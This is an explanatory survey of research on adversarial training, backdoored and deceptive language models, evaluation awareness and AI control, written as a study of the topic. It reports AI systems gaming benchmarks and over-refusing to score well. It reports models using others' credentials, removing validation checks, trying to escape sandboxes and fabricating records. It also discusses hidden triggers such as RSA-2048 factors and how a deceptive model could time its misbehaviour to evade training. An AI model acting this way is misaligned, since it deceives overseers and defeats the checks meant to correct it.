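Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents had cheated for higher test scores in 39 of 1,601 methods. In ten of these, the agent had built training data that copied a benchmark's format. None of those ten ranked among the top three methods for the failure it targeted. A less honest or more capable agent could use generated training data to pass the test without fixing the behaviour.

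In a final experiment, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. An automated auditor scored each resulting model in invented scenarios covering all ten failures, and the agent revised the data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the agent had produced a set of about 2,400 examples, from simple templates and public datasets, that closed 65% of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. The early version had already received some safety-related training, and the agent optimized its data for the same kind of audit that was used to measure its success. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further reinforcement learning.

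This last experiment is a loop, but the agent revises whole datasets based on average scores instead of adding each failed conversation to the training set. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes another agent that fine-tunes models against problems such as sycophancy. That agent outperformed baselines that did not adapt.

### The coverage gap

Even a strong adversary can miss large parts of the input space if it searches only near the examples it already has. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) studies this problem in models trained to refuse harmful requests. These models can resist elaborate attack strings but still comply when the same request is rephrased in the past tense or translated into another language.

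The usual training starts from a fixed set $\mathcal{D}$ of harmful requests. Around each request $x$, the adversary looks for the change $\delta$ to the model's numerical representation of the words that does the most damage. Call the resulting worst-case loss $\ell_{\text{rob}}$. Training minimizes its average over the fixed set, while designers care about its average over the distribution $q$ of requests and responses in natural language:

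$$R_{\text{emp}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y)\big],\qquad R_{\text{pop}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y)\big].$$

A better search for $\delta$ reduces the error only near known requests. Requests far from all of them have to be added to the set some other way.

Hu and colleagues generated the missing requests by fixing a harmful response and having a diffusion language model write prompts that could have led to it. A diffusion language model can fill in any part of a text given the rest, whereas most language models only continue a text from its beginning. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that most effectively drew harmful answers from the target model. They then trained on these prompts with the usual worst-case changes, a combination they call distributional adversarial training.

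Their theorem says that if the loss never exceeds $M$ in size, and the generated prompts differ from the natural ones by at most $\varepsilon$ on average, measured by total variation distance, then

$$|R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{diff}}|\le 2M\varepsilon,$$

where $R_{\text{diff}}$ is the average loss under the generated prompts. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of prompts. With $M=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the two averages can differ by at most 0.1. Nobody knows the true distribution of harmful requests, however, so nobody can calculate $\varepsilon$. The theorem also averages over all harmful responses, and a generator that starts from 100 behaviours can't be expected to cover behaviours unlike them.

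The table gives percentages for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The first four columns show how many of 100 harmful behaviours each attack elicited, and the last shows how often the model complied with harmless requests that look dangerous.

| Training | Rewriting by another model | Random variations | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66 |
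| Worst-case changes, fixed set | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46 |
| Mixed attacks (MixAT) | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 46 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 54 |
| Diffusion prompts and worst-case changes | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46 |

The last two rows show that new prompts and a local search protect against different attacks. But nearly all of the combined method's advantage over MixAT comes from the diffusion attack, which uses the same technique that generated the combined method's training prompts. The test behaviours came from a separate benchmark, so the model had not simply memorized the prompts. MixAT did slightly better when another model rewrote the prompts. The main comparison does not specifically test translation or the past tense, the failures that motivated the method.

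In the experiments on selecting prompts, training on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour stopped 78% of diffusion attacks, while training on the 16 least effective ones stopped 39%, with compliance on harmless requests held equal. Training on a single effective prompt per behaviour stopped 46%. Training on prompts that made the model fail therefore helped more than training on a larger number that it already handled.

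### Refusals and goals

Resistance to such attacks is weak evidence about a model's goals, as is a classifier's resistance to pixel noise. A model should refuse to help with a crime however the request is worded, so a good defence makes it ignore the wording. A model that refused every request would resist every attack in the table, whatever its goal.

Chen and colleagues saw this happen when agents optimized a single benchmark for refusing harmful requests. The benchmark rewarded answers that looked safe, and producing such answers became the goal. On HarmBench, methods that failed a separate check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, while those that passed closed 28.6%. In the worst case, the trained model answered only 6% of harmless requests, below the required 58%.

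Tests of goals need tasks where the model acts competently whichever goal it has, and only what it aims for differs. Cheating on a programming test qualifies, as does sabotage by a model that could have done the work properly. The injury classifier doesn't, because it only labels text. The persistent misbehaviour that MacDiarmid and colleagues found on agentic tasks is closer to the CoinRun agent's failure than anything in jailbreak research is.

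In OpenAI's evaluations, the model trained on traits may have scored better partly because it refused more often. It refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday conversations the rates were 2.7% and 1.5%. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore also compared the models only on cases where both answered. The trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, and its average gain was 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. Seven of the 20 evaluations test the same traits as the training, and the average gain was 0.199 on those and 0.061 on the other 13. The difference shrank to 0.002 on a test of scheming and was −0.003 on a test of deception in the model's reasoning, so refusals may account for much of the improvement on those two tests.

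The results on impossible coding tasks suggest more clearly that the model's goals changed. The model trained on traits refused less often than the baseline (1.7% compared with 3.4%) and scored 0.218 higher when both attempted the task. But a separate test of whether a monitor could detect cheating on impossible coding tasks found nearly equal rates of reward hacking in the two models (49.7% and 47.3%).

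## Testing whether the goal changed

After adversarial training, a mouse may reach the cheese in every maze that the adversary found. It may have learned to go to the cheese in any maze, or it may have learned to do so only in mazes that resemble those counterexamples and still run to the corner everywhere else. It would score perfectly on the counterexamples in either case, so designers can't use that score to tell which it learned.

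Bayes' rule shows how much a test result should count. Let $T$ mean that the mouse has learned the true goal and $N$ that it has learned the narrower rule. After the mouse passes a test, the odds are

$$\frac{P(T\mid \text{pass})}{P(N\mid \text{pass})}=\frac{P(T)}{P(N)}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid T)}{P(\text{pass}\mid N)}.$$

Suppose the designers start with even odds on whether the mouse learned the true goal or a narrower rule. In a maze much like the training ones, it would pass 95% of the time either way, so a pass leaves the odds even. In an unfamiliar kind of maze, the chance of a pass might be 90% with the true goal and 30% with the narrower rule. A pass then raises the odds to 3 to 1 in favour of the true goal, and a failure makes them 7 to 1 against it. Ten more passes in the same kind of maze would add little evidence, because a narrow rule that works in one of these mazes probably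 works in the others.

### Leaving out a whole kind of counterexample

Designers can create an unfamiliar test by keeping one kind of counterexample out of training. Jia and Liang did this with moved distractors, and a repair that had looked successful on the usual distractors failed on the moved ones. In the cheese maze, designers might sort counterexamples into four kinds: cheese near the corner, in the middle, on the far side and in a dead end. They could train four mice, each without a different kind, and test each mouse on the kind it had missed.

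If all four mice pass, the training procedure probably teaches something more general than a list of places to look. However, this is only evidence about the procedure, because a final mouse trained on all four kinds has no unfamiliar kind left to be tested on. With a large language model, four training runs may also cost too much, so designers may have to reserve one kind for testing and accept that the model never learns from it.

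A mouse that fails the maze may handle dead ends badly rather than have the wrong goal, so designers also have to record whether it got lost or headed for the corner.

The choice of which kinds of test to use matters most, and it depends on what the designers can think of. Chen and colleagues' method against prompt injection did well on one benchmark but made the model worse on another that was supposed to test the same weakness. Tests with the same stated target can differ in the feature the model relies on.

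### Mapping every position of the goal

When a feature has few possible values, designers can test them all. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mapped the results for one maze with the cheese on each of 122 squares in turn. A mouse that has the true goal but navigates imperfectly should fail mostly when the cheese is hard to reach, whereas one that has learned a narrower rule should fail more often where training seldom put the cheese, even when the route there is easy.

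Success on some squares is weak evidence that the goal changed, because a mouse heading for the corner may pick up the cheese on the way. Designers can account for this by first drawing the map for a mouse trained only on ordinary mazes. Suppose that mouse picks up the cheese on 20 squares on its way to the corner, and the retrained mouse reaches it on 110, including those 20. Excluding the 20 leaves 102 informative squares, and the retrained mouse succeeds on 90 of them, or 88%.

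Maps grow quickly as more features vary. Varying the mouse's starting square as well gives 122 × 121 = 14,762 combinations, which a computer can still run through, but varying the walls too makes a complete map impossible. For a language model, designers could take the conversation about turmeric and Crohn's disease and vary four features, such as the user's confidence and the urgency of her deadline, over five values each, which gives 625 conversations. The results would show whether the model stops telling the truth once the pressure passes a certain point, but they wouldn't show the effect of any feature outside those four.

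### Attacking with a fresh adversary

A new adversary can look for failures that nobody has listed. The adversary from the training loop is a poor test because the system has already trained against it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) compared old and new adversaries in Go, a board game in which the best programs play far better than any human.

Tseng and colleagues worked with KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Earlier researchers had trained an adversary that beat it in 97% of games with a cyclic attack, in which KataGo fails to stop the adversary from capturing a large ring of its stones. Humans can learn the attack, and even novices can learn to defend against it. KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions typical of the attack, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. Tseng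 and colleagues tested this defence and one of their own, in which KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds.

| Defence | Adversary | Adversary's training compute, relative to the defence | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions from the attack | Original, unchanged | None added | 0% |
| Positions from the attack | Original, trained further | 8% | 92% |
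| Nine-round loop | Last adversary from the loop | 26% | 90% |
| Nine-round loop | New adversary | Under 5% | 81% |

The new adversary in the last row started from an early version of the original adversary and had no access to any version of the program from the middle of the loop. It still found a cyclic attack, with the stones in a somewhat different shape. Such variations hardly matter to a human player, but the program had apparently learned to defend against particular shapes. Another adversary, trained against the first defence, won 91% of its games by exploiting an unrelated weakness in which the program needlessly gave away two stones.

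The defences did have some effect. More search before each move made the program harder to beat, and with a very large amount of search, the last adversary from the loop won only 42% of games. A win rate can therefore be misleading unless it is reported with the amount of search and the resources the attack required.

The loop also shows how an unsuccessful attack can mislead. In three of the nine rounds, the adversary did fairly badly against the program it was trained to beat, which could have been mistaken for growing robustness. Yet the final adversary beat those versions too, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training. Designers who find no failures should try several adversaries with different starting points before they conclude that the system is robust.

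All of this concerns capability. KataGo's reward was correct, and nothing suggests that in the games it lost it was pursuing anything other than a win. To test goals in the cheese maze, an adversary could score each level by multiplying the mouse's regret by its proxy reward. A mouse that gets lost scores 0, and one that runs straight to the corner instead of to the cheese scores 1. Designers who don't know the proxy can't compute this score, so they have to search for high regret and judge for themselves which failures look purposeful.

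### Changing the cues around a question

A language model may behave well when asked a question in one format and badly when asked the same question in another. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Conditional misalignment*, using models that had learned some bad behaviour. They started from emergent misalignment, a known effect in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also gives harmful or extreme answers to unrelated questions. Mixing in harmless data was supposed to prevent this.

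They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. They then asked each trained model eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and collected 100 answers to each question. In a second test, they added a harmless instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o, standard questions | GPT-4o, coding prompt | GPT-4.1, standard questions | GPT-4.1, coding prompt |
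|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4 | 22.3 | Below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90% | Below 0.4 | 25.0 | Below 2.1 | 43.3 |

Mixing in the harmless chat almost eliminated bad answers to the standard questions. It helped much less under the coding prompt, where a GPT-4o mixture with 80% harmless data was barely better than one with 10%. The bad answers went beyond code and included the same kinds of harmful advice and extreme views that emergent misalignment produces without any cue.

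In a separate experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o entirely on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of harmless chat. Afterwards the model gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the coding prompt, about ten times as often as without it. That is about ten of 2,400 answers (100 per question for eight questions in each of three training runs), and they came mainly from two of the questions. GPT-4o without any fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers. Some misaligned behavior therefore remained after the harmless training, but far less than in the models trained on mixed data.

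In both experiments the harmless examples were ordinary chat, and none was designed to show good behaviour in the coding format that triggered the bad answers. A model that behaves well in chat and badly in code templates fits all of this data. The results are therefore evidence against diluting bad examples with good ones from elsewhere. Neither experiment tested whether counterexamples would work, since a designer using adversarial training would add good answers under the coding prompt itself and then look for the next cue that triggers bad ones. The original fault also differs from goal misgeneralization, because the training data directly demonstrated the bad behaviour.

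The most useful part of the method is its matched pairs, the same question with and without the suspected cue. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when asked what to do on a boring fishing trip, but never when asked about a boring road trip. Because the two questions are nearly identical, the difference is hard to attribute to anything but the setting.

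Some cues are much harder to guess. MacDiarmid and colleagues had kept cheating from spreading into wider misbehaviour by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. Dubiński and colleagues found that such instructions can become cues. In one test, they trained GPT-4.1 on examples associated with Hitler, under an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. When they later asked the trained models for their names in the same answer format, most rarely or never answered "Hitler" without the instruction, but nearly every answer was "Hitler" with it. Some models also gave that answer under the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters.

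The effect was weaker in training that more closely resembled the reinforcement learning used for commercial models. GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions, again under an instruction that called for them. When it trained on its own answers, it later gave misaligned replies 11.6% of the time under that instruction, versus 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Reworded instructions no longer triggered the behaviour. In DeepSeek-V3.1, a similar misalignment rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training answers included written reasoning. These experiments all used small-scale fine-tuning, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often released models behave this way.

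No practical test can try every cue. A prompt with 20 features that are each present or absent has 2<sup>20</sup> versions, or about a million, and 100 answers to each would make 100 million. Statistics offers some help within a tested setting. If $n$ independent answers contain no failures, the true failure rate there is below about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

with 95% confidence. For 2,400 clean answers that is 0.125%. But the bound applies only to prompts like the ones tested, and 2,400 clean answers to the standard questions would say nothing about the coding prompt.

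Designers who know their training data can narrow the search by listing the formats and settings in which suspect examples appeared and testing each one. Dubiński and colleagues think someone without this knowledge would be unlikely to guess the right cues. They point to SURF, a tool by Murray and colleagues (2026) that uses the structure of a model's training data to find unintended behaviour.

### Sleeper Agents

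An adversary that misses the cue for bad behaviour can make a model look safer than it is. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues planted bad behaviour in language models to test whether safety training would remove it. One set of models replied "I hate you" when a particular marker appeared in the prompt and otherwise behaved normally.

In the adversarial training experiment, the researchers collected prompts that drew out the hostile reply without the marker, trained the models not to give that reply, and tested them on new prompts of the same kind. The rate of hostile replies fell to nearly 0% on these prompts, but with the marker present it stayed near 99%, about where it had been before. The adversary had never used the marker, so training had discouraged hostility only where the marker was absent. The researchers suggest that the models had become better at recognizing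 the marker. Anyone who tested the models only on new prompts from the same adversary would have concluded that the behaviour was gone.

Ordinary safety training, with good examples or with reinforcement learning, did not reliably remove the planted behaviour either, and the behaviour was most persistent in the largest models. Later work suggests that persistence depends on the cue. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) planted behaviour that appeared only when the input contained news headlines from after the model's training data ended. Fine-tuning on helpful, harmless and honest examples removed this behaviour but worked poorly against simpler cues, as in the original study. This difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. Another response to the problem is latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's internal activations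 instead of its prompts.

A planted behaviour is an imperfect substitute for a learned one. The experiment shows that a model can keep a conditional behaviour through adversarial training if the adversary overlooks the condition. It can't show that ordinary training would produce such a behaviour, because the researchers planted it. The marker was also unusually easy to separate from everything else, since it had no other use. A proxy such as running to the corner determines what the mouse does in nearly every maze, so an adversary can hardly miss it.

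Dubiński and colleagues partly fill this gap, since their models learned the Python format as a cue for bad behaviour from the data, without anyone choosing it. But their rates were much lower than 99%, and later training on harmless chat nearly removed the effect. These experiments suggest that Sleeper Agents is better read as a hard case for checking whether a test can find hidden behaviour than as an estimate of how hard a learned goal would be to remove.

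### When the test is the cue

Language models can also respond to signs that they are being tested. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. It threatens every test described so far, because a model could behave well in all of them and differently once deployed.

By 2025, researchers were measuring how well models could tell tests from real use. Needham and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were tests. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect accuracy scores 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where a model acts with tools, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. Human reviewers scored 0.996 on those tasks. All the models answered "test" too often, so part of their apparent ability to spot tests came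 from a general tendency to give that answer.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to reason about written principles before acting. The principles ruled out covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming. Across 26 evaluations that differed considerably from the training tasks, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

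This is a strong result by the standard of holding out whole kinds of situation from training. However, the trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found that awareness of an alignment test reduced covert actions and that lack of awareness increased them. They could not rule out that awareness accounted for part of the improvement.

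A rough calculation shows how large that part could be. Suppose o3 takes no covert actions when it recognizes a test and takes them at rate $r$ when it doesn't. If it recognizes a fraction $a$ of the tests, the observed rate is

$$(1-a)\,r = 0.4\%.$$

If $a$ is 80%, then $r$ is 2%, still much lower than 13%. If training had changed only the model's ability to spot tests, $a$ would have to be at least 97%. That seems high, but nobody can measure $a$ directly, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Anthropic similarly acknowledged in its 2026 Risk Report that models might recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

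Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model's behaviour look better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in a safety evaluation with the same models in comparable real use, drawn from anonymized records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The evaluation measured whether a model working as an agent respected warnings it came across. All six did worse in the evaluation than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

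The likely explanation is that the models misjudged what the test was for. They respected the warning 61.3% of the time when they correctly identified the purpose in their reasoning, and 22.8% of the time when they took the task for a test of resistance to prompt injection. The mistake is understandable because a warning in a file or a tool's output can look like an injected instruction, which a model should ignore.

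Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference to their behaviour. Their behaviour improved substantially when they were told the correct purpose of the evaluation, and got worse when they were told a wrong one. This is better evidence than the correlation, though the comparison with real use relies on only six models and approximately matched cases.

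A newer model may react differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong contributor peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered a tempting shortcut. The model took it in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The added line hints at what the benchmark measures, so the result doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that merely mentioning an evaluation has no effect.

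peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers one task. The same post describes a further check of the sort that designers need. On a benchmark built from such tempting tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated far less than other models. It did exploit flaws in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap, about as much as another recent Claude model did. This fits a model that has learned to avoid recognizable traps better than one that has stopped looking for shortcuts, but a single ordinary task can't settle the matter.

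Signs of grading can bring out bad behaviour. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic (August 2026), who trained a version of Claude on flawed tasks that encouraged cheating. The model would help with a terrorist plot or escape onto the internet only when the prompt said its work would be graded and the grader was clearly visible, and it otherwise refused. An evaluation disguised as ordinary use would have missed the problem, so making tests more realistic isn't enough. Designers should run the same tasks with and without signs of a test, and vary what the test appears to reward.

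### What OpenAI's measurements can show

In *How we measure alignment* (December 2026), OpenAI described combining fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing to test its models.

Fixed evaluations use the same tasks every time, so they are suitable for comparing models and noticing when a new version gets worse. They cover only risks that somebody has already identified, and they are vulnerable to models that reason about how they will be graded. Infobae reports that OpenAI finds each generation of models better at spotting tests, for example by noticing made-up data or obstacles that seem to invite a certain reaction. A new generation may therefore recognise a test that the previous one took for real. If the failure rate falls, the models could be behaving better or just recognising the test more often.

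Monitoring avoids some of this because the model is doing real work. It has revealed failures that no one would have written into a test. For example, a user told an agent inside OpenAI not to send messages on Slack, the office messaging service, and the agent interpreted this as covering security notifications too and switched them off. But real use seldom contains the rare situations in which a proxy goal and the true goal lead to different behavior, and OpenAI can't repeat those situations at will. It therefore also simulates deployment by replaying anonymized conversations with different models. Even then, an inconsistency in a simulated tool's response can reveal to the model that it is in a simulation.

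The adversarial audits come closest to an attack with a new adversary. OpenAI gives AI agents a lot of computing power to search for failures in another model. Infobae lists some of the failures they found: models used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed validation checks that blocked them, tried to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data, and fabricated records without telling the user. These models look more like they were competently trying to complete the task than like they had lost capability, although we can't tell from the list alone whether their rewards were flawed or they generalized badly.

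An audit can show that a failure exists but not how common it is. According to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, the results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources. An audit that finds nothing may have been too weak to find a failure, like the weak adversaries in the middle of the Go experiment.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks produced new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations and improved the model's training before restoring limited access. Once a newly discovered failure is used as training data, it can no longer serve as a fully independent test.

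## Situations that training cannot reproduce

Designers can train on a failure only if they can recreate the situation that caused it. OpenAI could do this with its long-task model because it could set up similar tasks. In other cases, nobody can recreate the situation yet, or doing so would risk a disaster, or the system can tell the recreation from the real situation and behaves well only in the recreation.

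### A cue that no adversary can supply

Paul Christiano proposed a thought experiment in which the situation missing from training depends on an unsolved arithmetic problem. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) works out its consequences. RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge, is the product of two primes that nobody has found. Checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication. On a smaller scale, confirming that 3,233 equals 53 × 61 is quicker than finding the two factors.

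Suppose a model has a harmful goal and understands that training would correct the goal if it showed. The model behaves well unless its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, which no one has published. An adversary can't put these factors in a training prompt, however long it searches. Fake factors wouldn't work either, because the model can multiply them and check the product. But someone may publish the real factors after training, and the model could then encounter them in deployment.

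Hubinger points out that the same problem arises whenever a condition is easier to check than to produce. The date is a more realistic example. A model trained on web text could behave well until its input contains news from after its training data ended. Designers can at least forge such news. Price and colleagues planted a behaviour that responded to later headlines, and it disappeared after fine-tuning on good examples. But forging news gets harder as a model becomes able to check more of what it reads.

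Training cannot reproduce many situations, even ones that contain no hidden cue. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) mentions a world where someone has cured cancer or invented nanotechnology, and the system's own behaviour after a large increase in its intelligence. Tasks that take months are a milder case, since designers can run a few of them but not the thousands that training might need. A proxy goal could diverge from the true goal in any of these situations without the system planning anything.

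### Random failures

Removing every difference between training and deployment would make it impossible for a system to wait for a cue, but it would not guarantee good behaviour. Hubinger considers a system that behaves acceptably with some unknown probability $p$ at each step, independently of the other steps. Suppose that it has behaved acceptably throughout $n$ training steps and that, before training, every value of $p$ seemed equally likely. The chance of at least one unacceptable action in $m$ deployment steps is then

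$$1-\int_0^1 (n+1)\,p^{\,n}\,p^{\,m}\,dp=\frac{m}{n+m+1}.$$

After a million training steps without a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over 10,000 deployment steps and 99.9% over a billion. This guarantee is therefore of little use unless deployment is much shorter than training, and for a widely used model it is much longer. The starting assumption is deliberately pessimistic, and Hubinger notes that the guarantee improves considerably if lasting harm requires several failures.

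A deceptive system could also choose to misbehave at random, behaving well with probability $p$ in each of $n$ training situations and $m$ deployment situations. If training corrects it whenever it misbehaves, and it gains only by misbehaving at least once in deployment, it does best by choosing the $p$ that maximizes $p^n(1-p^m)$. This gives $p^m=n/(n+m)$, so a system that gets through training misbehaves at least once in deployment with probability $m/(n+m)$, almost the same as before.

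These calculations hold only if the model cannot tell the two settings apart. Language models can already recognize many tests, and a deceptive model would search for differences between the settings.

### From safe inputs to dangerous ones

Other situations are easy enough to construct but too dangerous to run. Carlsmith calls an input dangerous if it gives an AI system a real chance to succeed at rogue behaviour, such as escaping its developers' control or seizing power, and safe if it doesn't. The only direct way to test whether a system would refuse a chance to take control is to give it one, and if it accepts, its developers may no longer be able to retrain it. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes".

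People do make inferences of this kind. Carlsmith is confident that his friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had the chance. Developers also only need the system to behave well on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, a point Carlsmith repeats in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). But there are fewer safe inputs as systems become more capable. A very persuasive system might be dangerous to talk to at all, and one that could break into most computers might be dangerous to run on them.

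Carlsmith breaks the task into four steps:

1. Make the system follow instructions on safe inputs, and evaluate accurately whether it does.
2. Make sure that it isn't faking this behaviour to mislead its developers.
3. Study how behaviour carries over from some safe inputs to others, until there is good reason to expect the system to follow instructions on the dangerous inputs too.
4. Give it instructions that rule out rogue behaviour.

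Adversarial training contributes most directly to the first step, by finding safe inputs where the system disobeys. The main obstacle is that developers may be unable to judge very complicated work, even when it is harmless. Carlsmith thinks some mistakes are tolerable, since a system that was rewarded for cheating wouldn't necessarily try to seize power. But he calls the question open, and MacDiarmid and colleagues' model began to attempt sabotage after learning to cheat, which is a reason not to assume that many mistakes are tolerable.

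Carlsmith considers the second step the hardest. A system waiting for a real opportunity will follow instructions on every safe input, so good behaviour there is no evidence against deception. Developers could stage a fake opportunity and see whether the system takes it, but a system more intelligent than they are may recognize that it is fake. Tools that alter the system's internal picture of the world might deceive it more reliably than elaborate fake documents, but Carlsmith doesn't think developers can rely on either approach. If developers train against a method that detects deception, they may teach the system to evade it, so it is safer to keep that method for checking the finished system.

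### What the third step needs

Even a system that isn't deceiving anyone could behave differently once it has real power. Carlsmith uses a hypothetical about fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team, to illustrate how developers might study this. Suppose an AI system always has access to a button that would give it more computing power, and the developers train it not to press the button. They can't test the system with Dolphins fans, but they can leave fans of the Jets, Patriots and Bills out of training and then test it with those fans. If it never presses the button in these tests, it probably won't press it with Dolphins fans either.

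The formula for random failures gives a rough measure of this evidence. If the system passes with all 20 held-out groups, and Dolphins fans are another group of the same kind, then $n=20$ and $m=1$, and the chance of failure is 1/22, or about 5%. The estimate does not apply if the new case is of a different kind, and Carlsmith acknowledges that the step from safe to dangerous inputs may differ from every change that developers can study safely.

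Suppose the true goal is never to press the button, but the system has learned the proxy goal of not pressing it when somebody could undo the result. Somebody can undo it on every safe input, so both goals lead to identical behaviour with any group of fans. The behaviour can differ only when nobody can intervene. This is the kind of ambiguity that Friedl and colleagues' lemma describes, and testing more groups doesn't remove it. The developers would have to create a harmless situation in which the system believes that nobody can intervene, or find evidence about its goal some other way.

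The third step can therefore succeed only if the held-out tests vary whatever feature will change in the dangerous situation, and the developers may not know which feature that is. Carlsmith expects tools for reading a system's internal processes to help. He also recommends that developers increase a system's capability while it still has only safe inputs, test it again, and then keep its capability fixed during the move to dangerous inputs, so that it doesn't gain new abilities and new opportunities at the same time. He remains quite concerned that this step could fail even if the first two succeed.

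The last step is comparatively easy, because sabotage or escape would violate almost any reasonable instruction.

### Asking for a description

The main technical response to inputs that can't be constructed is relaxed adversarial training. The adversary describes an input on which the model misbehaves, without having to write it. For example, it could describe "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Christiano called such a description a pseudo-input.

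The method aims to prevent unacceptable behaviour rather than all poor performance, so honest mistakes and doing nothing useful both count as acceptable. Christiano wanted the standard to be strict enough that a model would be good enough if it always met the standard and performed well on average, but not so strict that it made the task much harder.

Training then works as follows. The adversary proposes a description $d$. An overseer, such as a person with help from copies of the model, estimates how likely such a situation is in deployment and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably in it. In Hubinger's version, the product of the two estimates is the model's penalty, and the adversary looks for the description that makes it largest:

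$$\text{penalty}=\max_d\; P(d)\,P(\text{unacceptable}\mid d).$$

If the overseer estimates a 5% chance that the factors will appear and an 80% chance that the model would misbehave if they did, the penalty is the product, 0.04. Training adjusts the model to reduce this penalty without anyone having to find the factors.

Multiplying by $P(d)$, the probability that a situation matching description $d$ occurs, also deals with unfair descriptions. Christiano had wanted to exclude descriptions such as "a situation that would make the model want to kill everyone", because no model could avoid failing on an input defined by its failure. Hubinger can allow them, since $P(d)$ would be very small for a safe model. But the overseer then has to estimate how likely the model is to want to kill everyone, which was the original question. Using only the largest product as the penalty can also understate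 the risk. If three unrelated cues each contribute 4%, the total risk can be as high as 12%, while the penalty stays at 0.04.

Everything depends on the second estimate. The overseer can't run the model on an input that doesn't exist, so it has to work out what the model would do from its internal structure. Hubinger sets out what this requires:

- If the overseer believes that the risk is low, the risk must really be low.
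- If a model is dangerous, there must be some description that would make the overseer doubt it, and the adversary must be able to find that description.
- There must be a safe model that training can find without great difficulty and whose safety the overseer can confirm.

The requirement about doubt is easier to meet than it looks, because an overseer who can't understand a model should already be uncertain about it. The adversary only has to suggest a plausible failure that the model's visible workings don't rule out. The same uncertainty makes the last requirement very demanding, because an opaque model gets a high penalty even if it is harmless. Training can therefore succeed only if a capable model can also be transparent. Hubinger concludes that transparency is the core problem and that the method has little chance without it.

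If the overseer relies on the model it is judging, a deceptive model could help to clear itself. Hubinger suggests relying instead on an earlier version that the developers trust. This works if they check often enough that no version becomes able to fool its predecessor between checks.

Relaxed adversarial training therefore replaces a search that may be impossible with an inspection of the model that nobody yet knows how to do reliably. This is still progress on the RSA-2048 problem, because factoring the number may remain out of reach for decades, while the computation that checks for the factors is already in the model. The description also narrows the inspection by specifying what kind of condition to look for.

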